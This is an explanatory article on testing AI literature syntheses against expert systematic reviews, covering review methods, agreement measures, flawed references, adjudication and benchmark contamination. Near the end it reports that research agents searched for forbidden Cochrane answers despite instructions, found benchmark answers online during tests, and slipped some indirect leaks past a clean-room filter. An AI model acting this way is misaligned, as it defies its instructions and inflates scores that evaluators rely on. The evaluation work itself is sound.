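# Validating AI Syntheses of Scientific Literature Against Expert Reviews

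## What an AI synthesis is and what a comparison with experts must show

An AI synthesis is an AI-written summary of what a body of research shows. A user types a question, such as whether a herbal tablet helps people with insomnia, and the system searches for studies, reads some of what it finds and writes an answer with citations. Experts have long written such summaries themselves, and in medicine the most respected kind is the systematic review, in which they decide in advance how to search for, select, appraise and combine studies. Doctors and regulators act on systematic reviews, which makes these reviews a natural standard for judging AI syntheses. Validating AI syntheses means finding out how closely their conclusions match those of expert reviewers, and what kinds of mistakes they contain where they don't match.

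### How experts make a systematic review

Many of the written rules come from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research and a handbook on how to make them. Cochrane's *Searching for studies* (2022) lists ten steps, from defining the question to updating the finished review. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) list six in *Writing literature reviews with AI*. They class the first five as information retrieval, and the sixth is analysis and synthesis.

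A review starts with a question narrow enough to answer. Reviewers of treatments usually build it from a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (PICO for short). For example, does a herbal tablet at bedtime lengthen sleep in adults with insomnia, compared with a placebo? The team then writes a protocol, a plan of its methods. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) explain in *Starting a review* that reviewers often know some of the studies already, and that this knowledge can influence which eligibility criteria they choose or which outcomes they analyse. A protocol written before the results leaves less room for this. Cochrane also does not publish reviews by one person working alone.

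The search aims to find every eligible study, in any language, including work that never appeared in a journal. Whether a study gets published can depend on its results, so a search limited to journals may find too many studies with favorable results. The next step is screening, in which reviewers decide which of these studies meet the inclusion criteria. They usually read titles and abstracts first, then the full text of the studies that remain. Cochrane requires at least two people to make the inclusion decisions independently and to agree beforehand on how to settle disagreements. For the first pass through titles and abstracts, a second reader is desirable but optional.

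Data extraction means copying results and study details from papers into a structured table. Two people do this independently too, at least for the outcome data, because those numbers feed directly into the synthesis, as Cochrane points out. One trial may appear in a conference abstract, a journal article and a follow-up paper, and Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, insist that reviewers link such reports and count the trial once. This can be difficult, since the reports may share no authors and may even disagree about the results.

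Reviewers must also judge how far to trust each result. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, by Higgins, Savović and colleagues, describes RoB 2, the tool Cochrane recommends for randomized trials. The tool divides bias into fixed domains of trial design, conduct and reporting. The reviewer answers questions in each domain, and an algorithm proposes a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The rating applies to one result from a trial, so the same trial can have a low risk of bias for deaths and a high risk for self-reported pain.

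If the studies are similar enough, the team pools them in a meta-analysis. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain that most methods are variations on a weighted average:

pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / ΣWᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the effect found in study i and Wᵢ is its weight. The most common weight is 1/SEᵢ², where SEᵢ is the standard error, a measure of how imprecise the study's estimate is. Large studies have small standard errors, so they dominate the average. Deeks and colleagues warn that this calculation does not guarantee a correct result, because averaging a biased selection of studies gives a precise but wrong number.

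The last step is a conclusion with a stated certainty. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes GRADE, the scheme Cochrane uses to rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) explains that a moderate rating means the true effect is probably close to the estimate, while a very low rating means it is probably far from it.

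Schünemann and colleagues give the example of compression stockings on long flights. The stockings cut low-risk travellers' risk of symptomless blood clots from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, with high certainty. They also reduced leg swelling by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, but with low certainty, because the swelling measure was neither validated nor blinded. A synthesis that reported both benefits without the certainty ratings would get the direction of both effects right but still misinform readers about which result to rely on.

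This process is slow. A medical review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, and the number of studies to screen keeps growing.

### How an AI system makes a synthesis

Such a system is built around a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. The model writes search queries, and other software runs them and returns the results as text. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) built a test system that works this way. It gives the model a general web search, a search over passages from open-access papers, and a browser that returns the text of a page. Each search returns ten results unless the model requests more. The software adds every result to the model's context, the text from which it generates its next step, and the loop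 continues until the model writes its answer.

In this setup, the main model reads a summary of each web page written by a second, smaller model, which saves money and space. If the summary omits something, such as a wide margin of error, the main model doesn't have it when drafting its conclusion. The draft is written in fluent prose, and systems that give references attach them to particular sentences.

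Jung and colleagues describe the full job as retrieving and filtering evidence, reconciling conflicts, assessing quality and writing a conclusion, which resembles the expert procedure. But nothing forces the model to complete every step. Unless a developer or user supplies them, it has no protocol, no complete list of records to screen and no second reader. The New Republic contrasts tools such as Elicit and SciSpace, which take a typed question and return a summary with sources, with Nested Knowledge, which adds AI features to specialised software of the kind review teams already use. It also mentions two weaknesses that matter for testing: the tools cannot reach all the databases a librarian would search, and asking the same question on another day may produce different studies and a different answer. A score from a single run may therefore be partly due to luck.

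### Faithfulness, agreement and truth

When a developer says that its syntheses are accurate, it may mean that they are faithful to their sources, so that each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. It may mean that they agree with experts, whose answer serves as the reference standard (the answer that a test treats as correct). Or it may mean that they are true, so that a tablet, for example, has the effect the text describes. A synthesis can easily have one of these properties and lack another, as an invented example shows.

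Suppose three trials have tested the herbal tablet. A small one found 20 extra minutes of sleep, with a standard error of 10. Two larger ones found 0 and 2 extra minutes, each with a standard error of 5. The small trial was reported three times, in a conference abstract (19 minutes, on early data), a journal article (20 minutes) and a later paper on a subgroup (22 minutes). The larger trials are in a database that the AI system cannot search. The system finds the three reports and writes one sentence about each, with the correct number and citation. It then concludes that the evidence consistently shows a gain of about 20 minutes.

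The conclusion of that text is wrong, even though every citation in it is accurate. A review team that found all the trials would count the small one once and weight it at 1/10², or 0.01, against 0.04 for each of the larger ones. The pooled estimate is (20 × 0.01 + 0 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.04) / 0.09, or about 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 minutes less sleep to 10 minutes more, which is compatible with no effect. Treating the small trial's three reports as separate trials would make the error worse, because it would shrink the apparent standard error from 10 to about 6 and make the wrong answer look well established.

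Even thorough citation checking cannot detect a study that the system never found, but comparing the synthesis with the review team's conclusion would reveal the mistake. Suppose, however, that the two larger trials were never published and the review team missed them too, so the experts also report 20 minutes. The AI synthesis would then be faithful and agree with the experts, but it would still be false. If instead the larger trials came out a month after the review and the AI system found them, its synthesis would be right but would fail a test against the review.

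Nobody can score a synthesis directly against the truth, because the research is still trying to find out the truth about the tablet. Evaluators use agreement with experts instead, and Jung and colleagues explicitly define correctness relative to a trusted reference. This substitute is only as good as the reference, and expert reviews also contain errors. A mismatch between an AI synthesis and an expert review is therefore only a disagreement until somebody checks the studies to see which is wrong.

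### Four kinds of comparison

The easiest reference to obtain is an existing review. The tester turns the review's question into a prompt, blocks the system's access to the review, and compares the two conclusions. Jung and colleagues do this with Cochrane reviews, taking the question from the stated objectives and the answer from the authors' conclusions. This method can provide thousands of questions. Its drawbacks are that the published answer may have been in the model's training data and that it becomes outdated over time.

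Testers can instead ask specialists to write new answers for the test. No copies of these answers exist online, and the questions can be ones that users ask. But specialists' time is expensive, which keeps such tests small, and an answer written in an afternoon won't be based on a year of searching and double-checking.

In expert rating, specialists grade the AI synthesis for accuracy, completeness or usefulness without a reference text. They may read it mixed in with human-written syntheses. Rating can assess qualities that are hard to capture by matching statements, but it depends heavily on what the raters know. In the insomnia example, a rater who looked up the three citations but had never heard of the larger trials would have no reason to mark the synthesis down.

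A stage-by-stage test compares decisions made along the way, such as which records the system kept, which numbers it copied and how it judged the risk of bias. Its advantage is that it shows where the system went wrong. In the insomnia example, testing the search would reveal the missing trials, and testing data extraction would reveal the triple counting. But a system that scores well at each stage can still produce a mediocre synthesis. If a system got each of five stages right 95% of the time, failures were independent, and any one failure spoiled the conclusion, the conclusion would be sound in 0.95⁵ of cases, or about 77%.

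### The basic measures

Screening illustrates the measures most clearly. Suppose a search returns 1,000 records, the experts include 50 of them, and an AI system sorts the same records as follows.

| | Experts include | Experts exclude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| AI rejects | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists more often call recall, is the share of the experts' inclusions that the system kept, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of their exclusions that it rejected, 855 of 950, also 90%. Precision is the share of the system's selections that the experts would include, 45 of 140, or 32%. Precision is low because eligible records are scarce. A false-alarm rate of 10% among 950 irrelevant papers produces 95 false alarms, more than the 45 correct finds. Sensitivity usually matters most in screening,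 because reviewers can discard wrongly kept papers later but tend not to recover wrongly rejected ones.

Testers can also measure precision and recall on finished prose if they first break it into claims, which are single checkable statements. If an AI synthesis makes 10 claims and the reference standard supports 7 of them, its factual precision, in its simplest form, is 70%. If the reference standard makes 8 claims and the synthesis covers 4 of them, its factual recall is 50%. Both measures weight all claims equally, so a critical error, meaning one that could change a decision, counts no more than a minor one.

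These measures need one side to serve as the answer key. When two experts grade the same synthesis, neither is the key, and the usual measure is how often they agree after an allowance for luck. The standard form is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 share this form and differ in how they estimate chance. In the screening table, if one treats the AI system and the experts as two raters, observed agreement is (45 + 855) / 1,000, or 0.90. For kappa, chance agreement comes from each rater's own habits. The system keeps 14% of records and the experts 5%, so two raters deciding at random at those rates would agree 0.14 × 0.05 + 0.86 × 0.95 = 0.824 of the time. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824), or 0.43.

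AC1 calculates chance agreement from the average inclusion rate, here 9.5%, as 2 × 0.095 × 0.905, or 0.172. This gives an AC1 of 0.88, twice the other coefficient, although both are calculated from the same table of decisions.

The gap comes from the rarity of inclusions. When nearly every case falls into one category, kappa's correction for chance agreement becomes so large that raters who agree on 90% of cases can get a mediocre score. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call this a paradox and argue the merits of AC1. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* reports Gwet's objection that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's estimate of it can reach 1. A kappa of 0.43 is "moderate" under a popular set of labels, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions against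 applying those labels to AC1.

However, AC1 can also be misleading. If a system rejects all 1,000 records, it agrees with the experts on the 950 exclusions, so observed agreement rises to 0.95, and AC1 is also 0.95. Kappa is 0, and sensitivity is also 0 because the system found none of the 50 studies that the review needed.

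## How reliable expert reviews are as a reference

Most of these measures treat the experts' answer as correct. However, researchers have found that it is fairly common for experts to make mistakes and for the evidence to allow more than one defensible reading, so a mismatch between the AI's answer and the experts' is not necessarily an AI error.

### Missed studies

*Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial of how many eligible studies screeners overlook. The researchers randomly assigned 280 volunteers to screen 100 abstracts each, on either a drug topic or a public health topic, through the online platform Cochrane Crowd. They took the correct answers from two published systematic reviews. People screening alone missed 13% of the relevant studies on average (95% confidence interval 9% to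 19%), while pairs missed 3% (1% to 5%). Pairs also let through more irrelevant papers, with a specificity of 69% compared with 79% for single screeners.

If two screeners made their mistakes independently, they would both miss 0.134 × 0.134, or 1.8%, of the relevant studies. The observed rate, before rounding, was 2.5%. Chance could explain a gap that small, but it would not be surprising if screeners tended to miss some of the same studies, because an abstract that leaves out the key detail can mislead both of them.

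Most of the volunteers rated their own screening experience as good or very good, but a team that knows its topic may do better. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* found only four evaluations with experienced screeners, covering 23 screenings, each by one person. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* reports that the median share of missed studies was 5%, ranging from 0 to 58%. It also mentions one study in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in 3 of 6 cases, and another in which it changed none.

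Even a carefully made review is therefore likely to lack a few eligible studies. Cochrane makes a second reader optional for screening abstracts, so a tester should check how many people screened them before treating a review's list of studies as complete.

### Wrong numbers

Expert reviews can also contain data extraction errors. In 2007, Gøtzsche and colleagues checked 27 published meta-analyses, as described in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*. They picked two trials at random from each meta-analysis, and two people independently extracted the data again. The results were standardized mean differences, which express the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that trials using different scales can be averaged. A discrepancy of more than 0.1 counted as an error, and 17 of the 27 (63%) had an error in at least one of the two trials.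 Many common treatments have an effect of only 0.1 to 0.5 on this scale, so an error of that size can matter.

The largest study of data extraction errors in systematic reviews is *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022). They checked the data for 10,386 trials in 201 systematic reviews of treatment harms against the original sources. They could not reproduce the reviewers' data for 1,762 trials (17%), and 171 reviews contained at least one such trial. In one meta-analysis, the reviewers recorded 482 patients with heart failure in a group where the trial had reported 68. They had entered the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects.

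About 30% of the problem cases were ambiguous because nobody could tell where the reviewers' number had come from, so some of those numbers may be right. Excluding these cases still leaves an error in about 12% of trials. These errors occurred even though 83% of the reviews stated that two people had extracted the data.

Most of the errors had little effect on the conclusions. When Xu and colleagues recalculated 288 meta-analyses with corrected data, the effect changed direction in 10 (3.5%) and gained or lost statistical significance in 19 (6.6%). Jones and colleagues, whose study is also covered in the 2017 survey of extraction errors, found mistakes in at least half of a set of Cochrane reviews, but none changed a review's conclusions. An expert review is therefore a safer reference for whether a treatment helps than for how much it helps. Serious harms are an exception because they are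 rare. If a trial has two deaths in one group of 50 and one in the other, miscounting a single death can turn a doubled risk into no difference.

The same kinds of mistake occur outside medicine. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* examined 20 highly cited meta-analyses in strength and conditioning research. Five contained effects larger than 3 standard deviations, which is implausible for most training programmes. In 13 of the 22 extreme values, the reviewers had mistaken the standard error for the standard deviation. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, so with 25 people per group this mistake multiplies the effect by five, turning a moderate effect of 0.6 into 3.0.

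### When experts read the same evidence differently

Some disagreements between reviewers involve no mistake. In *Disagreements in meta-analyses using outcomes measured on continuous or rating scales* (Tendal, Higgins and colleagues, 2009), five experienced methodologists and five PhD students each extracted data for the same 10 Cochrane meta-analyses. They worked independently for a week from the review protocols and trial reports, without the finished reviews. Two people counted as agreeing if their results differed by less than 0.1. Across all possible pairs, they agreed on 53% of trials and only 31% of pooled results. The methodologists agreed with each other more often than the students did on single trials (61% against 46%), but hardly more often on pooled results.

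Errors explained only part of the disagreement. More often, people chose different follow-up times, control groups or measurement scales, or disagreed about whether a trial belonged in the analysis. One protocol specified "long term" results, meaning anything beyond 26 weeks, and the two trials together reported five follow-up times that qualified. Each of the five was chosen by at least one of the ten people, for a plausible reason. Another trial did not report standard deviations. The five methodologists each estimated a different value, and the students left the trial out.

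Finished reviews probably vary less than this experiment suggests, because its participants worked alone, under time pressure and mostly outside their specialties, while real teams discuss their differences. But Tendal and colleagues expected that one pair of reviewers would still often disagree with another, and a published review reflects only one team's choices.

The clearest comparison of whole teams concerns rhBMP-2, a protein that surgeons use in place of a bone graft to make vertebrae grow together. After a controversy about its harms, the manufacturer, Medtronic, gave its trial data to the Yale University Open Data Access project, which commissioned separate reviews from the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University. Both teams received the same research aims, the same funding and the same patient-level data on 17 trials with 2,091 participants, and neither knew what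 the other was doing. Their reviews appeared on the same day in 2013. Low, Ross and colleagues later compared the results in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews* (2017). In the table, a value above 1 means the outcome was more frequent with rhBMP-2, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25), all operations | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24), operations from the front; 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41), operations from the back |
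| Cancer at 24 months | not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer up to 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

Both teams restricted their meta-analyses to randomized trials in spinal fusion, found similar rates of most side effects, and estimated nearly the same cancer risk over 48 months. But they disagreed about fusion. York concluded that rhBMP-2 makes successful fusion more likely but reduces pain too little to matter to patients, while Oregon concluded that it has no proven clinical advantage over a bone graft.

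The data behind these two statements hardly differ. York pooled all types of operation, while Oregon analysed each type separately because surgeons regard them as different procedures. For operations performed from the back, Oregon's estimate was higher than York's overall figure, 1.16 against 1.14. But it came from 637 patients rather than York's 1,078, so its confidence interval was wider and included the possibility of no effect. Low and colleagues considered both approaches defensible but disagreed among themselves about how much the differences mattered.

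An AI synthesis that said "rhBMP-2 increases fusion rates" would be correct according to York's review but wrong according to Oregon's. One that said "the benefit to patients is small at best, and a cancer risk cannot be ruled out" would agree reasonably well with both. How much experts disagree therefore depends on how finely the test distinguishes between their conclusions. These two teams also started from the same data, which made agreement more likely. Teams that run their own searches can also differ in which studies they find.

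### A set of reviews unfit to serve as a reference

Both reviews in the rhBMP-2 case were competent, but some reviews of AI in education were not. The Hechinger Report counts 39 meta-analyses of whether AI helps students learn, all of which report substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a professor at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, audited 14 of them in 2026. Those 14 had appeared in 11 journals, several from major academic publishers, and had been cited more than 3,000 times.

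O'Neill found that the meta-analyses averaged results that were too different to combine. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that one combined a study of primary school physical education with a study of simulations for medical students. Learning, motivation and mental health went into the same average, and a few of the underlying studies did not use AI at all. In one experiment, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions, which is weak evidence about AI. O'Neill also found impossible statistics and references to papers that probably don't exist. *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, by Ben Williamson for the National Education Policy Center, reports O'Neill's verdict that none of the 14 meta-analyses gave sound support for its own conclusions.

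Wang and Fan's meta-analysis, one of the most cited in the field, appeared in 2025 in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Nature Portfolio journal. The publisher retracted it about a year later, as 404 Media reports in *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. The retraction note, which *LLAMA LIMA* (2026) quotes, refers to "discrepancies in the meta-analysis".

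O'Neill's audit is a preprint and covers only about a third of the meta-analyses, but a larger study is consistent with it. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a preprint by František Bartoš and coauthors, reanalysed 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. Adjusting for publication bias shrank the average benefit to about a third of its original size, with an interval that extended to zero. O'Neill's own preliminary analysis of 44 well-designed experiments gives an average of roughly zero. Stanford researchers reviewed 1,686 papers and found only 52 that tested the effect of a specific intervention, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). Students who used AI for explanations or practice generally learned more than those who used it to do their work, but neither use helped consistently.

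If a tester had scored AI syntheses against these meta-analyses, a system that repeated their abstracts would have scored close to 100%, and a system that reported the evidence as too weak to support a conclusion would have failed. Requiring several reviews to agree would not have helped, because all 39 agreed. They drew on a literature in which positive results were more likely to be published, so their agreement added little independent evidence.

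### The limit an imperfect reference sets

If the reference is wrong on a share r of items, a perfect AI system will disagree with it on those items, so its score will be at most about 1 − r. With r = 5% and 1,000 test items, the perfect system would score about 950, or 95%. The limit is approximate because the number of faulty items varies between samples. A test of 200 items would contain 10 faulty ones on average, but 5 or 15 would not be unusual.

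A value of 5% is realistic for some questions. Xu and colleagues found that correcting extraction errors alone changed the statistical significance of 6.6% of the meta-analyses they could recalculate.

If an expert review is right 95% of the time, a system that has learned to reproduce it, mistakes included, scores 100% when tested against it, while a system that is always right scores only 95%. When good systems are compared, a difference of two or three points near the top may therefore reflect how well each one imitates the review.

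A score below the limit is also hard to interpret. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and scores 94%, disagreeing with the reference on 6% of them, while the reference is wrong on 5%. If the system is right wherever the reference is wrong, those questions account for 5 of the 6 percentage points of disagreement, and the system's error rate is 1%. If it instead makes all the same mistakes as the reference, all 6 points are its own errors, and the 5% it shares with the reference brings its error rate to 11%. A developer cannot use this reference to show an error rate below 1%, however many questions the test contains.

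### Improving the reference

The easiest remedy is to choose better reviews. Testers can grade candidates with AMSTAR 2, a checklist for the quality of systematic reviews, and drop those with critical flaws. In some fields, this leaves few reviews to use. *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* covered 220 meta-analyses, of which 137 had more than one critical flaw. The most common flaw was ignoring the risk of bias in the included studies when interpreting the results. Environmental reviews have similar gaps. In *What evidence exists on salmon farming?*, 43% of the reviews did not describe how the reviewers had extracted the data.

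Checklists of this sort cover a review's methods but not the accuracy of its numbers. The critique *Intermittent Catheterization* found that, in one analysis from a 2014 Cochrane review, the data for six of the eight trials did not match the original publications. So it's worth recalculating a few results from each review that passes. *Development of a checklist to detect errors in meta-analyses in systematic reviews* lists typical mistakes to look for, such as confusing standard errors with standard deviations, or counting one control group twice when a trial compared two drugs with the same placebo.

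Another remedy is to ask several experts to answer separately before they see each other's work. If three experts are each wrong on 5% of items and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Real experts share textbooks, databases and blind spots, so the gain will be smaller. Recruiting them from different institutions or schools of thought should reduce this overlap. The tester should also keep the individual answers, because the majority verdict alone doesn't show whether the experts disagreed.

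Even a well-chosen reference will contain errors, and its disagreements with the AI system are a good place to look for them. In adjudication, specialists go back to the studies and decide which was right. The developers of otto-SR, an AI system for systematic reviews, did this and found eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed.

1. The tester lists every item on which the AI system and the reference differ.
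2. An assistant rewrites both answers in the same plain format, so that the style doesn't give away the source. The adjudicators see the answers one at a time, in random order.
3. Two specialists who did not work on the reference receive the original studies. Each decides separately whether the answer is correct, wrong, defensible but open to dispute, or impossible to settle from the studies.
4. A third specialist rules on cases where the two differ, and the tester records the split.
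5. The tester corrects the reference, scores the AI system again and publishes both scores.

Blinding matters because an adjudicator who knows which answer came from a machine may judge it more harshly, or more kindly if they like the product. The exclusion in step 3 is there because people tend to defend their own work.

Some items will remain unresolved, and for those the reference should record that experts differ. In the rhBMP-2 case, a yes-or-no answer on whether the protein improves fusion would require an arbitrary choice between York and Oregon. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gives a more recent example from data analysis, in which AI agents with opposing personas analysed the same datasets and reached opposite conclusions. Three human reviewers then checked 40 of the analyses, and at least two reviewers found no major methodological errors in 31 of them, including analyses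 on both sides of each question. The reviewers also agreed little with one another (average AC1 of 0.30). Experts can agree just as little when they label single claims.

A tester should label an item as contested only when adjudicators have found both positions on it defensible. Otherwise, the tester could apply the label to every awkward result. On contested items, the tester can give full marks to a synthesis that reports the disagreement and partial marks to one that picks a defensible side without mentioning the other. The report should state how many items are labelled contested.

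### Errors that adjudication leaves hidden

Adjudicating the disagreements doesn't catch mistakes that the AI system and the reference share, because nobody rechecks the items on which they agree. The following hypothetical test has 1,000 yes-or-no items.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI system right | 910 | 30 |
| AI system wrong | 40 | 20 |

The system is right on 940 of 1,000 items, so its true accuracy is 94%. It agrees with the reference on 930 items, 910 that both got right and 20 that both got wrong, so it scores 93% before adjudication, one point too low. Adjudicators then examine the 70 disagreements. If they judge every one correctly, they find 40 errors by the system and 30 in the reference. The tester corrects those 30, which raises the system's score to 96%, two points above its true accuracy.

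Any error from checking only the disagreements inflates the AI system's score. Each ruling either confirms that the system was wrong, which leaves the score unchanged, or clears it, which raises the score. Only a check of the agreements could lower it. The bias will be largest where the system and the experts are most likely to share mistakes, for example when the reviews were in its training data or when it draws on the same skewed literature as the experts. On AI in education, a system that repeated the published meta-analyses would have produced almost no disagreements to adjudicate.

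Studies of human reviewers have the same gap. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* counted a decision as an error if it conflicted with the team's own final list of studies. If both screeners wrongly rejected a paper, it never reached that list, and their decisions counted as correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested a language model that labels comments from peer reviews, and re-examined every disagreement between the model and the main expert on 908 items. The model had rejected 41 comments that both experts called correct and accepted 13 that both called incorrect. Re-examining disagreements is a good way to learn how the model fails, but it cannot uncover comments that the model and the experts both misjudged.

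The remedy is to have the specialists also adjudicate a random sample of the agreements, mixed in with the disagreements so that they can't tell which is which. In the example, 20 of the 930 agreements are wrong, so a sample of 150 should contain about three errors. That implies 930 × 3/150, or roughly 19, errors among all the agreements and an estimated accuracy of 94%, which matches the true accuracy. The estimate has a wide margin of error because three is a small count, but the specialists examine 220 items instead of 1,000.

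A second AI system could check all 930 agreements overnight, but it may have learned from the same texts as the first and may make the same mistakes. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration that AI agents produce and update, used a separate agent as an auditor and acknowledges that agreement with this auditor does not establish accuracy against an independent reference.

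## Choosing questions and blocking access to the published answer

After finding trustworthy reviews, a tester needs to turn them into questions and stop the AI system from looking up the experts' answers. Jung and colleagues at Princeton University did both for SciConBench, a set of medical questions made from Cochrane reviews. By October 2026, the set had grown to 9,214 questions.

### Turning reviews into questions

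Jung and colleagues had a language model rewrite each review's objectives as a question, and they kept the review authors' conclusions as the answer. For example, one review aimed to assess the benefits and risks of medical treatments before surgery for uterine fibroids. The model turned this into a question about the benefits and risks of those treatments for women awaiting the operation.

Two medical students then checked 100 of the questions. They judged 92% faithful to the review's objectives and 96% clear and answerable, and 92% contained all the PICO elements that the objectives mentioned. One of the failures came from a review of stem cell injections for knee arthritis. The review's second aim was to keep the evidence up to date through a continually revised "living" review. The model merged the two aims, so the question also covered how a living review could help keep the evidence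 current. An AI system that answered this part would probably make claims that the reference doesn't support, and lose marks for them.

At a rate of 8%, about 740 questions in the full set would be unfaithful. That rate has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, and the students measured their agreement on only 10 questions before labelling most of the rest alone. Faulty questions lower the highest achievable score, just as faulty answers do. Proofreading 9,000 questions would take a lot of work, but a tester who uses a few hundred can read them all.

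At the start of each month, software adds questions from new Cochrane reviews to SciConBench and replaces reviews that have newer editions. SciConBench reports results on a fixed core set and on "panels" of reviews published in the same month. The core set allows a fair comparison between models released at different times, while the panels contain answers that recent models are less likely to have seen. Three control models stay the same from month to month. If all three score lower on a new panel, its questions are probably harder.

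### Answers in the training data

If a review was in a model's training data, the model may be able to repeat the review's conclusion from memory. Blocking websites does not prevent this.

The usual defence is to use only reviews published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. When a test compares several models, the latest of their cutoffs applies to all of them. Jung and colleagues used a cutoff of the end of January 2025, which left 268 of the 9,107 reviews they had at the time. They measured quality by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if factual precision and factual recall are both high. They calculated that 268 questions were enough to detect an F1 difference of about 0.037 between two models.

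Later models will be trained on more recent reviews, so they may have seen answers that today's models haven't. That is the main reason for adding questions every month. Some developers also don't publish their models' training cutoffs. Jung and colleagues warn that four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in the same study may have scores that are too high because their cutoffs are unknown.

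The date rule has another gap. Cochrane updates its reviews, and Jung and colleagues cite an earlier study showing that most conclusions stayed the same after an update. A model trained on the 2019 edition of a review may therefore be able to reproduce most of the answer to a question based on the 2025 edition. A stricter test would use only reviews with no earlier edition, though this would leave fewer questions.

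*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) used a looser date rule. It includes 81 meta-analyses published between 2018 and 2025, and most of that period falls before the cutoffs of the models tested. But the sample is balanced across publication years, so a tester can compare a model's scores on meta-analyses published before and after its cutoff. A sharp drop after the cutoff would suggest that the model had been answering from memory.

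### Answers found during the test

An AI system with web access can also find the answer while it is taking the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in six sets of medical questions and distinguished three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, a search returns links to the test itself, such as the page where its dataset is stored. In the next, the system opens a page that contains the question, or the passage it came from, but not the answer. In the worst, the page also contains the answer.

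Older question sets leaked most, probably because exam-preparation sites and forums have had longer to copy them. Tongyi Deep Research, the main agent studied, found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage raised scores by up to 4%. This figure is less certain than the counts of leaks because it comes from comparing different questions. On a set of 149 very hard questions, Tongyi scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on those where its searches had turned up no links to the test. On MedMCQA, where leaks were far more common, it instead scored higher on the questions without such links (90.2%) than overall (87.3%). The comparison assumes that both groups of questions are equally hard, but an agent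 may search longer on hard questions and so come across more leaks.

Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same questions with and without access to the answer. They had also found that telling agents in the prompt not to use Cochrane reviews was not enough. Hayoung Jung, the study's first author, writes in a blog post that the logs showed agents looking for the reviews anyway.

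### How the clean-room filter works

In a clean-room test, the AI system can search the web but cannot reach the published answer. Jung and colleagues placed a filter between the model and its search tools.

1. The tester gives the filter the title and publication date of the review behind the question.
2. The model sends a search query or asks for a web page, and the tool fetches the result.
3. The filter removes search results from Cochrane's own web domains.
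4. It removes results whose title contains the word "Cochrane" or matches the title of a Cochrane review.
5. It removes results published after the review, because later articles may repeat its conclusions.
6. If the model has asked for a page, the filter blocks content that contains the word "Cochrane" or the review's title.
7. The model receives whatever is left.

For systems that regularly used general web search, the filter removed material from 50–82% of those searches. It intervened in at most about 7% of page visits.

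To measure the filter's accuracy, Jung and colleagues checked 150 outputs by hand, 50 from each of the three search and browsing tools. The filter had blocked half of these outputs and let the other half through. The filter detected leaks with a precision of 93% and a recall of 97%. It had caught every copy of the target reviews, and the leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage.

The recall figure is probably too high for normal use, where the filter lets through far more pages than it blocks. The published rates for web pages correspond to 22 real leaks among 25 blocked pages and one leak among 25 that got through, so recall in the sample was 22/23, or 96%. But when OpenAI's o3-deep-research ran the test, the filter blocked only 6.1% of its page visits. In 1,000 visits, it would block 61 pages, about 54 of them real leaks. If one in 25 of the other 939 pages also leaked, the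 filter would miss about 38 leaks, and recall would be 54/92, or 59%. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed leak. Checking a few hundred of the pages that got through would make it more reliable.

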